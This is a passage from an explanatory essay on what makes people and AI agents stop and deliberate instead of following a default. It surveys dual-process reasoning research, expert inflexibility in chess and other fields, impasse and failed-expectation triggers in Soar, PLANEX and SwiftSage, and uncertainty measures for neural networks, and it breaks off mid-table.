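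De Neys avoids this problem by dropping the first assumption. In his account, fast thinking can produce both answers, each with its own strength, and the person becomes more uncertain as the strengths become more similar. Deliberation starts when uncertainty passes a threshold. Suppose this happens when the gap in strength is below 0.3. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" 0.2, the gap is 0.7 and the person answers straight away. If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the person stops to think. Like the energy measure of conflict, this uncertainty can be calculated without knowing which answer is right.

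There is good evidence that correct answers can come from fast thinking. In two-response experiments, many people whose final answer is correct gave the same answer the first time, even under time pressure and with a distracting memory task. *The smart intuitor* reports that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with correct first answers, but only at 0.22 with the tendency to correct a wrong one. People with more capacity seem to do well on these problems mainly because they have better intuitions.

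Dewey points out that this evidence undermines only part of the traditional view. Even if fast thinking produces both "10 cents" and "5 cents", it may still tend to select "10 cents", so most people who choose "5 cents" have deliberated. But deliberation doesn't guarantee that a person will choose "5 cents". According to *The Dual Process model*, a person who fails to override the stronger intuition may use the extra thinking to find reasons for it (rationalization).

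*Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* tests De Neys's main prediction more directly, by changing the strength of the competing intuitions. It gave 263 people group problems like the one about Jo, but some descriptions fitted two stereotypes instead of one. With more conflict, people took longer, were less confident and gave more weight to group sizes. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of easy and tricky problems, because the researchers added conflict deliberately. The longer times suggest deliberation but could also come from slower competition between intuitions.

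### Does the trigger need a conflict?

Thompson's theory avoids the switch problem in another way, by rejecting the bat-and-ball argument's assumption that the trigger has to respond to a conflict with the correct answer. Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, argue that the feeling of rightness can be weak just because an answer was slow or difficult to produce. A person can therefore start to deliberate about "10 cents" before thinking of "5 cents". The theory treats conflict as one of several influences on the feeling. This solves the logical problem, but the trigger is only as good as its cues. When fluency is the only cue and "10 cents" comes quickly, the person will not deliberate.

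Newman and Thompson also object that De Neys's model leaves out strong feelings that an answer is wrong. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Botswana can still be sure that it isn't Edinburgh. Low uncertainty in the model means that one answer is clearly ahead, so it is hard to see how the model could represent certainty that the leading answer is false. Kołeczek and Sekerdej (2023), in *Switching between system 1 and system 2*, suggest that the model might be repaired by letting an intuition compete with its own negation. The conflict would then be between "10 cents" and "not 10 cents", and the person would not need the intuition "5 cents". They also recommend adding disfluency, the experience of difficulty, to the model.

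Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, call the threshold "mysterious" because the model does not explain what sets it. They list influences on how long people reason and what they answer, including instructions to be logical, time pressure, thinking habits and anxiety. They also object to the rule that deliberation lasts as long as uncertainty stays above the threshold, because a person who could never resolve the uncertainty would have to think forever.

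Ackerman's *diminishing criterion model*, published in 2014, has two stopping rules. A person stops when confidence in the current answer reaches a desired level, which falls as time passes, or when they reach a time limit beyond which they are reluctant to continue. Suppose someone starts by requiring 90% confidence and lowers the requirement by 10 points every 15 seconds. They will reject an answer they are 60% confident in at first, but accept it after 45 seconds, even if they are no more confident. In experiments, people gave final answers with confidence as low as 20%, even when they could have said "I don't know".

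The same answer with the same feeling can thus lead to more thought at one moment and none at another. Ackerman and Thompson note that a person who answers "10 cents" may have a strong feeling of rightness, may accept a weak one as good enough, or may not think the problem is worth the effort. A more accurate feeling of rightness would help in the first case, but the second calls for a stricter threshold and the third for a better reason to care about the answer.

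### Doubt as an emotion

The theories so far treat the signal as a judgement of certainty. Cortial, Prado and Caparos, in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, argue that these theories neglect its emotional side. In their view, the trigger is doubt, an unpleasant state that people deliberate to escape. Petrova (2026), in *Why thinking hard feels bad*, describes two experiments in which they tested this idea with syllogisms. In the first, people had ten seconds per problem and then rated how blocked or confused they felt and how unpleasant the thinking was. Conflict problems produced more doubt.

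The second experiment used the two-response method, with less than three seconds for the first answer. People who then reported more doubt spent longer rethinking, were more likely to change their answer, and more often said that they had reflected. Those with intense doubt often abandoned their first answer, while those with mild doubt tended to think briefly and keep it, which Cortial and colleagues interpret as rationalization.

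This pattern could explain why people who lose a little confidence in "10 cents" still give that answer, as their doubt is too mild to make them deliberate. The evidence does not yet show that the unpleasantness itself starts the deliberation. The researchers varied the conflict but only measured the doubt, so both the doubt and the longer thinking could have come from the difficulty of the problem. The ratings were also self-reports, and someone who says they feel "blocked" may be describing the problem as much as an emotion.

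### Reasoners without a competing intuition

De Neys's solution to the switch problem assumes that the person already has some intuition favouring the correct answer. Brisson and colleagues expect such intuitions only for simple problems that people have met often enough to develop a sense of their structure. On this view, conflict detection depends partly on past learning and should fail where that learning is missing.

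The results from younger adolescents fit this expectation. De Neys and colleagues gave the same problems to 13-year-olds, whose confidence fell by only 4% on conflict problems, compared with 10% among the 16-year-olds. The younger pupils who got the first group problem wrong were 83% confident, compared with 82% on the control, so they apparently noticed nothing wrong. The researchers think the younger pupils' ability to monitor conflict was immature, but these pupils may instead have had weaker intuitions about probability, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

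A complete novice may find it easier to notice the need to stop and think. Ackerman and Morsanyi note that people facing an unfamiliar problem may have no ready answer, or only several weak ones. Having no answer is a clear sign that they need to think, ask for help or give up. The danger is greater for someone with a single strong default, because no other answer conflicts with it and, if it comes quickly, it also feels right.

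Letting an intuition compete with its negation doesn't fully remove this danger, because people need some relevant knowledge to sense that an answer is wrong. They can reject Edinburgh as the capital of Botswana because they know something about Edinburgh. Someone who had never heard of either place would have no such feeling, and if a confident friend had once told them that Edinburgh was the answer, they would probably repeat it without hesitation.

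## When experts miss a changed environment

Experts have unusually strong learned defaults. A fire commander or a chess master often knows what to do at a glance, and is usually right. Psychologists disagree about whether their experience makes experts slower or quicker to notice that a situation no longer fits what they know.

### When to trust an intuition

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying how firefighters and other professionals use intuition successfully, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his on experiments in which intuition failed. After several years of trying to locate their disagreement, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of the issues that mattered. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer.

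On this view, skilled intuition needs an environment with valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could observe and what happens next. It also needs enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and unambiguous feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. We shouldn't expect the same of stock pickers, because the price of a stock already reflects any public information that would predict its future. People can still develop skill when chance affects outcomes. Poker players can, for example, because good bets pay off in the long run, even though any one of them may lose.

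Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

Confidence is not one of the conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, not on how good it is, so it has much the same weakness as the feeling of rightness. Confidence can still become accurate where feedback is good. Larrick and Feiler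 (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. But in another study they review, information technology specialists gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer, and fewer than half of the ranges did.

Both conditions concern the environment in which the expert learned, so an expert can meet them fully and still go wrong when that environment changes. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural supports. The firefighters have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves. Kahneman and Klein add that even without a change, most professionals have *fractionated expertise*, or skill at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and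 neither they nor their clients can easily tell where the skill ends. The experts Klein studies seem less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman studies. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, tend to refuse questions outside their field, perhaps because they get clear feedback and mistakes have direct consequences for them.

### Recognition and violated expectations

Klein's account of how experts decide, the *recognition-primed decision model*, came out of research on fire commanders in the 1980s. He and his colleagues expected the commanders to compare two options, but they usually considered only one. A commander recognises the kind of fire, thinks of a plausible action, and imagines carrying it out in this particular building. If the imagined action works, the crew goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander modifies it or, when no easy change will fix it, moves on to the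 next most plausible action. Recognition supplies the learned response, and the mental simulation is a brief deliberation about it.

The simulation tests the action, but the commander may also have misjudged the situation. In the fuller version of the model in Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998), recognising a situation also creates expectations about what will happen next. When events violate them, the expert stops to reconsider what kind of situation this is. Suppose a commander takes a fire for an ordinary kitchen fire and expects water to weaken it. If the flames come back as strong as before, the diagnosis may be wrong, and the commander can pull the crew out before knowing why.

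Experts can be good at noticing anomalies even though their confidence is a poor guide, because noticing an anomaly and judging one's own intuition are different skills. Kahneman and Klein point out that noticing an anomaly means detecting a broken pattern in the outside world, which people can practise. Some physicians, for example, can tell that a case fits no familiar category and needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Judging one's own intuition would mean detecting patterns in one's own thinking, and even experts seem to be bad at that.

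The signal works only if the change produces an event that contradicts an expectation while there is still time to act. Mental simulation also offers little protection in a changed environment, because the commander imagines the outcome using the same knowledge that suggested the action. Klein's field studies can't establish how often experts miss an anomaly. Researchers in this tradition mostly choose experts by their reputation among colleagues, and usually judge performance against what the best practitioners do. Counting misses requires problems with a known best answer, which chess can provide.

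### A good move that hides a better one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The first five had the same long solution. The next two also had a shorter solution, but more than 80% of people kept using the long method. When a later puzzle could be solved only by the short method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, after the German word for a mental set.

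Luchins's participants had only a few minutes' practice. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes an experiment on chess players who had spent years learning their defaults. The researchers showed players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the "smothered mate", a famous five-move sequence that ends with the king trapped behind its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Players were asked for the shortest win and had no time limit. Those who missed the three-move solution then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second version.

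| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

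International masters facing the familiar solution did about as well as Class A players without it, and masters did about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the familiar solution had reduced the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. Each group had only six to 11 players, but a second experiment, with new experts, the same weaker players and four more ordinary positions, gave the same estimate. In that experiment, the three expert groups had success rates of 92%, 69% and 35%, compared with 91%, 66% and 47% for the weaker players without the familiar move.

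The effect shrank as skill rose. Every grandmaster in the first experiment saw the smothered mate first and then found the shorter mate, typically within about seven seconds. On an easier problem in the second experiment, even the candidate masters all found the best move.

All of the players looked for something better than their default, as the instructions prompted them to, so these failures did not come from acting without stopping to think. Masters and candidate masters who missed the short mate typically gave up after about eight seconds. With the familiar mate removed, masters took 44 seconds on average to find the short one and candidate masters took 120. Bilalić and colleagues reject lack of effort as the explanation, because the successful players searched no longer than the others. But a master who needs 44 seconds and stops after eight would probably fail even with an unbiased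 search. The players had already found a winning move, so they had no sign that they should continue.

The experts' search was also biased. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes recordings of expert chess players' eye movements. Their first idea drew their attention towards information that fitted it and away from information that didn't, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports a similar bias in another eye-movement study, of experts and novices.

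In most of these positions the familiar move still won, so missing the better one did little harm. Sheridan and Reingold also used positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. This gives Klein's model some support, since a player who expects a checkmate and finds that it doesn't work has had an expectation violated. But players can notice the flaw only if it appears in what they check. In one of the four positions in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13% of candidate masters found the best move.

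Their third experiment, with 12 specialists in one line of play, comes closer to a changed environment. The players all knew that a certain pawn advance was right in the standard position but wrong when a particular bishop stood on a different square. In the test position the bishop was on that square, but a knight had also moved, which made the advance right again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the other seven players did. Most of the players considered the advance but rejected it. The bishop's position had been a reliable sign that the advance would fail, and it was still just as noticeable when it was no longer reliable.

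Experts also underestimate how often others miss such changes. Bilalić and colleagues showed both checkmates from the first experiment to 12 strong players, who estimated that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did.

### New rules for bridge players and accountants

In a study published in 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play modified versions of the game against a computer. Some changes affected only how the game looked, as new names for the suits would, while others altered its deeper structure. Bilalić and colleagues report that the experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to the deep changes, while changes in appearance hurt the novices more. The usual explanation is that experts find it hard to suppress their automatic procedures, while novices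 have fewer to unlearn.

Later writers have made this result sound stronger. Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, says that experts generally suffered more than novices from any rule change, which does not fit the difference found between deep and superficial changes. The experts still played the modified game better than the novices, and their larger drop in performance may partly reflect their higher starting level.

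The tax study often cited beside it also has a more complicated result. In *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning*, Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991) asked introductory tax students and experienced tax practitioners to read a decided case and then solve a new problem. In the first experiment, both groups made limited use of the earlier case, regardless of experience. In the next two, the researchers encouraged people to process the case in a more useful way and gave them several similar cases. This helped the students but made the practitioners worse. The harm was confined to the more experienced practitioners, apparently because the help brought to mind a well-practised rule that interfered with the new information.

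Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, found that knowledge unrelated to a task can interfere with it. People had to find a word that goes with each of three others. For example, "glass" goes with "plate", "broken" and "shot", but a baseball fan may get stuck on "home", which goes with only the first two. People who knew more about baseball did worse on misleading items like this.

Bilalić and colleagues object that the bridge and baseball studies tested experts outside their own field, because the bridge experts played a game with different rules and the baseball fans solved word puzzles. They also cite two conflicting studies of people who serve drinks for a living. The first found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than others at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.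 The objection is a good reason not to call experts inflexible in general. It is weaker against the claim that they do badly after a change, because an expert whose environment changes without warning is in much the same position as a bridge player with new rules.

### Does more expertise improve detection?

The chess experiments are the best evidence that greater expertise protects against a misleading default. Players weaker than the candidate masters also failed to find the short mate when the smothered mate was available, so knowing less did not help at any level. But a strong player could already have learned all of the better moves. Bilalić and colleagues think the grandmasters found them because they had met such patterns more often and could retrieve them more easily. That advantage would not help if the game changed in a way that no player had met before, and the tax study, where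 the most experienced people did worst, suggests that it can then become a handicap.

Wiley describes research on radiologists that fits both views. Compared with novices, the radiologists remembered the abnormal features of X-rays better but were noticeably worse at recognising normal X-rays they had already seen. Training had taught them which abnormalities matter, and they paid less attention to everything else. Such experts should detect familiar anomalies quickly but be slow to notice a change in something that never used to matter.

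Some of this inattention is reversible. Wood and Lynch (2002), in *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning*, found that consumers who already knew more about a type of product learned less about a new product of that type because they did not pay attention, although they were capable of learning more than other people. Larrick and Feiler report that when information about a new allergy medicine included a cue that it was new, the knowledgeable consumers paid close attention and learned more than the others. The cue signaled that their knowledge might be out of date, whereas the help in the tax study gave the practitioners more cases to think about and brought the old rule to mind.

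## Impasses and failed expectations as triggers

The knowledgeable consumers needed an outside cue that their knowledge was out of date. Computer scientists have looked for cues that a program can detect on its own, and two have been especially influential. An *impasse* occurs when a program cannot select a next step from its stored knowledge. A *failed expectation* occurs when the world does not match what a plan predicted. A cook whose recipe is missing its last page has reached an impasse. A cook whose sauce is still thin after the recommended ten minutes has a failed expectation, even though the recipe gives the next step.

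An agent can detect an impasse before it acts, by looking only at its own knowledge, but it must observe a result to detect a failed expectation.

### How Soar gets stuck

Soar, the problem-solving program in which Botvinick and colleagues found a hint of their conflict theory, dates from the early 1980s. In the classic account, *SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987), every goal below the original task comes from an impasse. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes how the program later gained reinforcement learning and new kinds of memory.

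All of Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. At each step, Soar fires every rule whose conditions are met, and continues until no rule would add anything new. Some rules propose a move by marking it as acceptable. Others add preferences, for example that a move is the best, is better than another, or should be rejected. A fixed procedure then removes any acceptable move that a rule has rejected or that another move clearly beats. If one move is left, Soar selects it. If several are left and the rules have marked them as equally good, Soar picks one, at random if necessary. In most other cases, it has reached an impasse.

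Soar therefore distinguishes between lacking the information to rank moves and having information that either move will do. The energy measure of conflict cannot distinguish these cases, because two equally active responses give the same value in both.

Laird and colleagues list four kinds of impasse:

| Impasse | When it occurs | Example with toy blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several moves remain and no preference separates them | Soar could move block A or block B and has no rule that ranks them |
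| Conflict | Preferences contradict each other | One rule ranks moving A above moving B, another ranks B above A |
| No change | The procedure finds nothing to change | Soar has selected a move but has no rule for carrying it out |
| Rejection | The current choice is rejected and nothing can replace it | Soar has tried every move and ruled all of them out |

The procedure that detects these impasses contains no knowledge of blocks or any other task. It needs no threshold because it either reaches a choice or fails to.

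When Soar cannot decide what to do next, it automatically creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. A set of 52 general rules, written in advance, supplies default ways to do this. When moves tie, the default is to evaluate them, if necessary by trying each one on an internal copy of the problem. These trials can reach impasses too, which lead to further subgoals. Choosing which move to try first would produce another tie, and so on without end, so the default rules mark the order of the trials as indifferent. If the trials don't distinguish between the moves, the rules mark the moves themselves as indifferent and Soar picks one.

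Suppose that blocks A, B and C are on a table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Any block can go on top of any other, so there are six possible moves. Without rules to rank them, Soar reaches a tie. In the subgoal, it tries each move and, in this example, counts how many more the tower would need. Putting B on C leaves one, while every other first move leaves at least two because Soar would have to move the same block again. The subgoal therefore produces a preference for putting B on C, which resolves the tie, and Soar makes that move.

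Soar then stores the result as a new rule, a process called *chunking*. It traces back through the rules that fired in the subgoal to find which facts the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of the new rule, with variables in place of the particular blocks. In effect, the rule is "if the goal is x on y and y on z, and all three are clear and on the table, put y on z first". The next time Soar has to build such a tower, this learned rule fires immediately, which prevents the tie that triggered deliberation.

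Chunking can greatly reduce the work Soar does to solve a problem. On one sliding-tile puzzle, Soar examined 20 states without chunking and 15 with it, because chunks from early in the puzzle helped later on. It examined only 10 when it solved the same puzzle again. In a more realistic test, a version of Soar worked out how to configure computer systems for a manufacturer. One task took 1,731 decisions without chunking, 485 with it, and seven on a second attempt.

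### Rules that hide an impasse

A chunk leaves out everything that did not affect the original result. This lets it apply to new cases, but it can also make the chunk overgeneral, so that it fires in situations where it gives the wrong result.

In the tower example, suppose Soar also has a rule that marks a state as a failure if a cracked block supports another block. None of the blocks was cracked when Soar learned the chunk, so this rule never fired and the chunk has no condition about cracks. Later, Soar has to build the same tower, but C is now cracked. Without the chunk, Soar would reach a tie, simulate putting B on C, and mark the result as a failure. But the chunk gives it a preferred move at once, so it reaches no impasse and runs no simulation. The rule about cracks fires only after Soar has actually put B on C.

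Laird and colleagues found a milder version of this in the configuration tests, where overgeneral chunks sometimes led the search down the wrong path and Soar took time to recover. They also note that chunks inherit any flaws in the method used to evaluate moves.

Repairing a faulty rule is awkward because chunking adds rules but never changes existing ones. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) proposes correcting the decision and leaving the faulty rule in memory. Rejection overrides the other preferences, so a new rule that rejected putting anything on a cracked block would be enough to save the tower. But Soar must first detect that the decision needs correcting.

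That is difficult when the old rule works badly without failing outright. Tambe and Rosenbloom (1993), in *On Masking Effect*, studied a Soar agent that crosses a simulated landscape of walls while another agent tries to catch it. On one trip the agent did not know where its pursuer was, so it planned a short route that avoided likely ambush points and stored the plan as a rule. On a later trip it did know, and the stored route led towards the pursuer. Fresh planning would have found a way around the pursuer, but the rule supplied the old route before any planning began. The agent could still hide, plan again and reach its destination late. Tambe and Rosenbloom point out that methods for repairing rules after a failure do not help here, because there was no explicit failure to trigger them. They compare the effect to Einstellung, which the chess masters showed when they saw a familiar mate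 and missed a shorter one.

### Checking the rest of the plan

Work on failed expectations began with Shakey, a robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972. According to *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), it could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects. A program called STRIPS produced its plans, and another called PLANEX carried them out. PLANEX had to cope with wheels that slipped and boxes that the robot pushed to the wrong place.

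It used a chart called a *triangle table*, which Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, also used to store plans in a general form for later problems. The table records which effects of each step the later steps rely on. An effect can matter only to what comes after it, so the entries form a triangle. From the table, PLANEX can read off what must be true at any point for the rest of the plan to work. For the tower, the conditions are:

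| Point in the plan | What must be true | What to do if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A is on B, B is on C | Stop |
| Before the second step | B is on C, A and B are clear | Put A on B |
| Before the first step | A, B and C are clear | Put B on C |

After each action, PLANEX looks for the latest point in the plan whose conditions hold, here by checking the table's rows from the top. If B has fallen back onto the table, the conditions for the second step fail but those for the first step hold, so the robot puts B on C again. If someone has already put B on C, the robot skips that step. If someone has put a fourth block on A, no row's conditions hold and STRIPS has to make a new plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the first version, which also carried out only the part of the plan that the task still needed.

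This is a better test than asking whether the last action worked, because an action can fail without affecting the plan, and an earlier result can be undone even when the latest action succeeds. The table also reduces false alarms, since PLANEX ignores changes that the plan doesn't depend on. But the table's conditions come from the planner's description of its actions, so the table will leave out cracks if that description does.

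PLANEX also does not respond when a much better way to reach the goal appears outside the plan. Every condition for the old plan still holds, so the robot continues with it.

### When to reopen a settled plan

An agent that stopped to weigh every new opportunity would get little done. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argue that one of the main purposes of a plan is to limit further reasoning. In their design, a *compatibility filter* first checks new options against the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates about the options that fit and normally drops the rest without further thought.

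Some options that conflict with the plan are still worth considering, however. A *filter override mechanism* therefore checks for particular conditions, such as a serious danger or an unusually large gain, and sends an option to deliberation if it finds one. Like any trigger, the override has to be quick.

Bratman and colleagues classify what can happen to an incompatible option. Suppose a courier is driving towards a bridge and hears that a ferry is about to leave. Working out which route is faster would take five minutes.

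| Does the override fire? | What deliberation shows, or would have shown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The ferry saves 20 minutes | Caution pays, with a net gain of 15 minutes |
| Yes | The ferry saves two minutes | The courier changes plan but loses three minutes overall |
| Yes | The bridge is faster | The courier wastes five minutes |
| No | The bridge is faster | Boldness pays, because the courier avoids useless thought |
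| No | The ferry saves two minutes | Boldness still pays |
| No | The ferry saves 20 minutes | The courier loses a net gain of 15 minutes |

In the cases where the ferry saves two minutes, the courier's default is wrong, but finding that out would take five minutes, so keeping the default is not clearly a miss. An override should therefore be judged by the value of the deliberation it starts as well as by whether the default was wrong. Later experiments tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans in worlds that change at different speeds.

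Tambe and Rosenbloom used filters similarly for the stored routes. A quick filter raised an alarm whenever the agent knew the pursuer's position. This produced false alarms when the pursuer was too far away to matter, so a slower check then simulated the stored route against that position. On the longest route, planning from scratch took 340 simulation cycles, while the check took 30 to confirm a good route and 11 to reject a bad one. The check therefore saved 310 cycles after a false alarm and added only 11 after a correct one. On the four longer routes, the check was worth running unless at least 95 to 97% of the quick filter's alarms were correct, and the filter was not that accurate. Combining a crude trigger with a brief second check works when checking a plan takes much less computation than making one.

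### Explaining the surprise

PLANEX can repeat a step or request a new plan, but it always keeps the same goal. In *goal-driven autonomy*, an approach developed mainly from the late 2000s, a failed expectation can also change the agent's goal. The agent detects a discrepancy, looks for an explanation, forms a new goal if the explanation warrants one, and decides which of its goals to pursue. In a standard example, a naval convoy is delivering equipment when an escort ship detects an unknown vessel. Although nothing has yet gone wrong with the delivery, the convoy could turn back or stop while escorts identify the vessel.

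One purpose of the explanation is to filter out false alarms, which are unexpected events that aren't problems. Loud music in a shared flat may be equally unexpected on two evenings but a problem only on the evening when a flatmate is studying for an exam.

What the agent notices also depends on which expectations it checks. If the convoy checks only the effects of its last action, it will confirm that it has reached the next point on its route but may not notice that cargo has gone overboard. If it compares the entire scene with its prediction, it will register every passing fishing boat as a discrepancy. Some systems check everything the plan should have achieved so far, and others check what the remaining steps need, as with the triangle tables. All of these checks require a model that makes definite predictions. When chance strongly affects outcomes, the agent also needs a threshold for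 how large a departure counts as a surprise, which Soar did not need.

In *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis (2005) apply the same idea to the agent's own decision-making. Their *metacognitive loop* has three steps: *note* that something is wrong, *assess* it, and *guide* a response into place. The response may alter the part of the agent that made the faulty decision. They intend the loop to remedy brittleness, the tendency of programs to break down when conditions differ slightly from what their designers expected.

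*The metacognitive loop I* adds the loop to programs that learn from reward. Suppose such a program has learned that one corner of a grid gives a high reward, and someone moves the reward to the opposite corner. An ordinary learner will eventually adapt, but only by unlearning the old values visit by visit. A learner with the loop can note that the expected reward is missing, assess whether this is bad luck or a lasting change, and respond by exploring more or discarding what it learned.

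*Toward Domain Neutral Human Level Metacognition* tries to make the assessment general, so that a designer does not have to anticipate every problem. It uses three structured vocabularies to classify anomalies and link them to responses, and applies this approach to a simulated autonomous vehicle. A sensor reading that stays the same when it should change, for example, may mean a broken sensor whether the machine is a car or a submarine. Assessment and guidance, however sophisticated, begin only after the agent has noted an anomaly, and what it can note depends on the expectations it already has.

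### Language models that never run out of moves

Soar can get stuck because its rules may not select an action. A language model always produces a next word, so it has no natural equivalent of a tie or a rejection. Designers of language-model agents therefore look for impasses outside the model, in how the environment responds to its actions.

SwiftSage, which researchers introduced in 2023, is a clear example. It carries out simple science tasks in a simulated world that it reads about and acts in through text. A small model called Swift, trained on successful action sequences, proposes one action at a time. A much larger model called Sage takes over to plan several actions when any of four conditions holds:

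- Swift has gone five steps in a row without reward.
- Swift proposes an action that is invalid in the current situation.
- The action is a critical one, such as giving the final answer.
- The result suggests that something unexpected has happened, such as finding a door locked.

The invalid action is close to an impasse, since Swift has failed to supply a usable next step. The locked door is a failed expectation. The lack of reward is a weaker kind of failed expectation, because the agent expects progress in general rather than a particular result. The condition for critical actions depends on the stakes and can fire when nothing has gone wrong. None of the four relies on a model's reported confidence, which is an advantage if that confidence is unreliable.

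On the benchmark it was built for, SwiftSage did much better than Swift alone and better than several agents that used a large model throughout. This shows that the combination works, but not how much each trigger contributes or whether the triggers would work elsewhere. The simulation flags invalid actions and gives points for partial progress, whereas an agent that edits documents or sends emails may get neither kind of feedback, since a wrong email is still a valid action. Counting steps without reward also raises false alarms on tasks where progress comes late, and it misses an agent that earns points while doing the wrong thing. Researchers have also tested progress-based triggers in the video game *Doom*.

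### Warnings that come too late

Even a trigger that fires reliably may fire too late. The 1987 version of Soar did not interact with an external environment, so a misleading chunk could waste time but not damage anything. The drivers who had lost priority at a familiar junction reached no impasse, because their learned response supplied a next step. If they overlooked the sign, their first failed expectation might have been another car in front of them.

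Tambe and Rosenbloom considered running their check only when the pursuer intercepted the agent. Interception is much better evidence of a bad route than the pursuer's location, and the agent could learn from it for future trips, but by then it is too late to avoid the pursuer on the current trip. Checking earlier means relying on weaker evidence and accepting more false alarms.

An agent can reduce the danger by deliberating before any step it cannot undo, even without an impasse or a surprise, much as SwiftSage deliberates before a final answer. But the agent has to know which steps are irreversible, and in an unfamiliar situation that knowledge may also be out of date.

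## Measures of uncertainty and novelty

Like a language model, a neural network that chooses between actions always produces an output, even in an unfamiliar situation. A designer who wants a warning has to get it from the scores the network computes for its options or from comparing the new input with the training data.

### Five scores

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork and its network assigns a probability to each turn. Designers can use several scores to judge whether the more probable turn might be wrong.

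| Score | Formula | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | max p(c) | Low |
| Predictive entropy | −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) | High |
| Ensemble disagreement | (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)² | High |
| Distance from the training data, or density under it | (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), or −log p̂(x) | High |
| Prediction error of a world model | ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² | High |

Here p(c) is the probability of option c, and the top-class probability is the largest of these. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the options. With two options, it ranges from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 1 bit for an even split. With more options, distributions with the same top-class probability can have different entropies. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.5 bits.

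An ensemble is a set of M networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting points. In the formula, pₘ is the probability that member m gives to one option, and p̄ is the average over members. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that five members are common and that adding more brings diminishing returns. Five networks need five times the computation of one.

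The distance formula, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input x is from the training average μ. In this row, Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training data varied in each direction, so a deviation adds more to the score in directions where the data varied little. With a single feature, the score is the square of the number of standard deviations between x and μ. The density formula estimates how common inputs like x were in training, p̂(x), and takes the negative logarithm of that estimate. Both formulas can use the raw input or the features a network computes from it.

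A *world model* predicts the next state ŝ′ from the current state and the chosen action, and the agent compares this prediction with the state it then observes, s′. Like the failed expectations in earlier planning systems, a mismatch can trigger deliberation, but the error also measures how far the prediction was off. If the model made only one prediction, chance events would constantly set off this trigger. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) therefore draws many predictions from several models and uses the smallest error as the score, so that an outcome the models treat as one of several possibilities does not raise it.

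### Ignorance and chance

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the world, such as the fall of a fair coin. Entropy is high in both cases. To separate them, researchers usually subtract the average entropy of the individual members from the entropy of their averaged prediction:

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

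The remainder, the mutual information, serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Like the variance, it is zero when all members give the same probabilities. With four members at the fork, the scores come out as follows:

| Members' probabilities of turning left | Entropy of the average | Mutual information | Variance |
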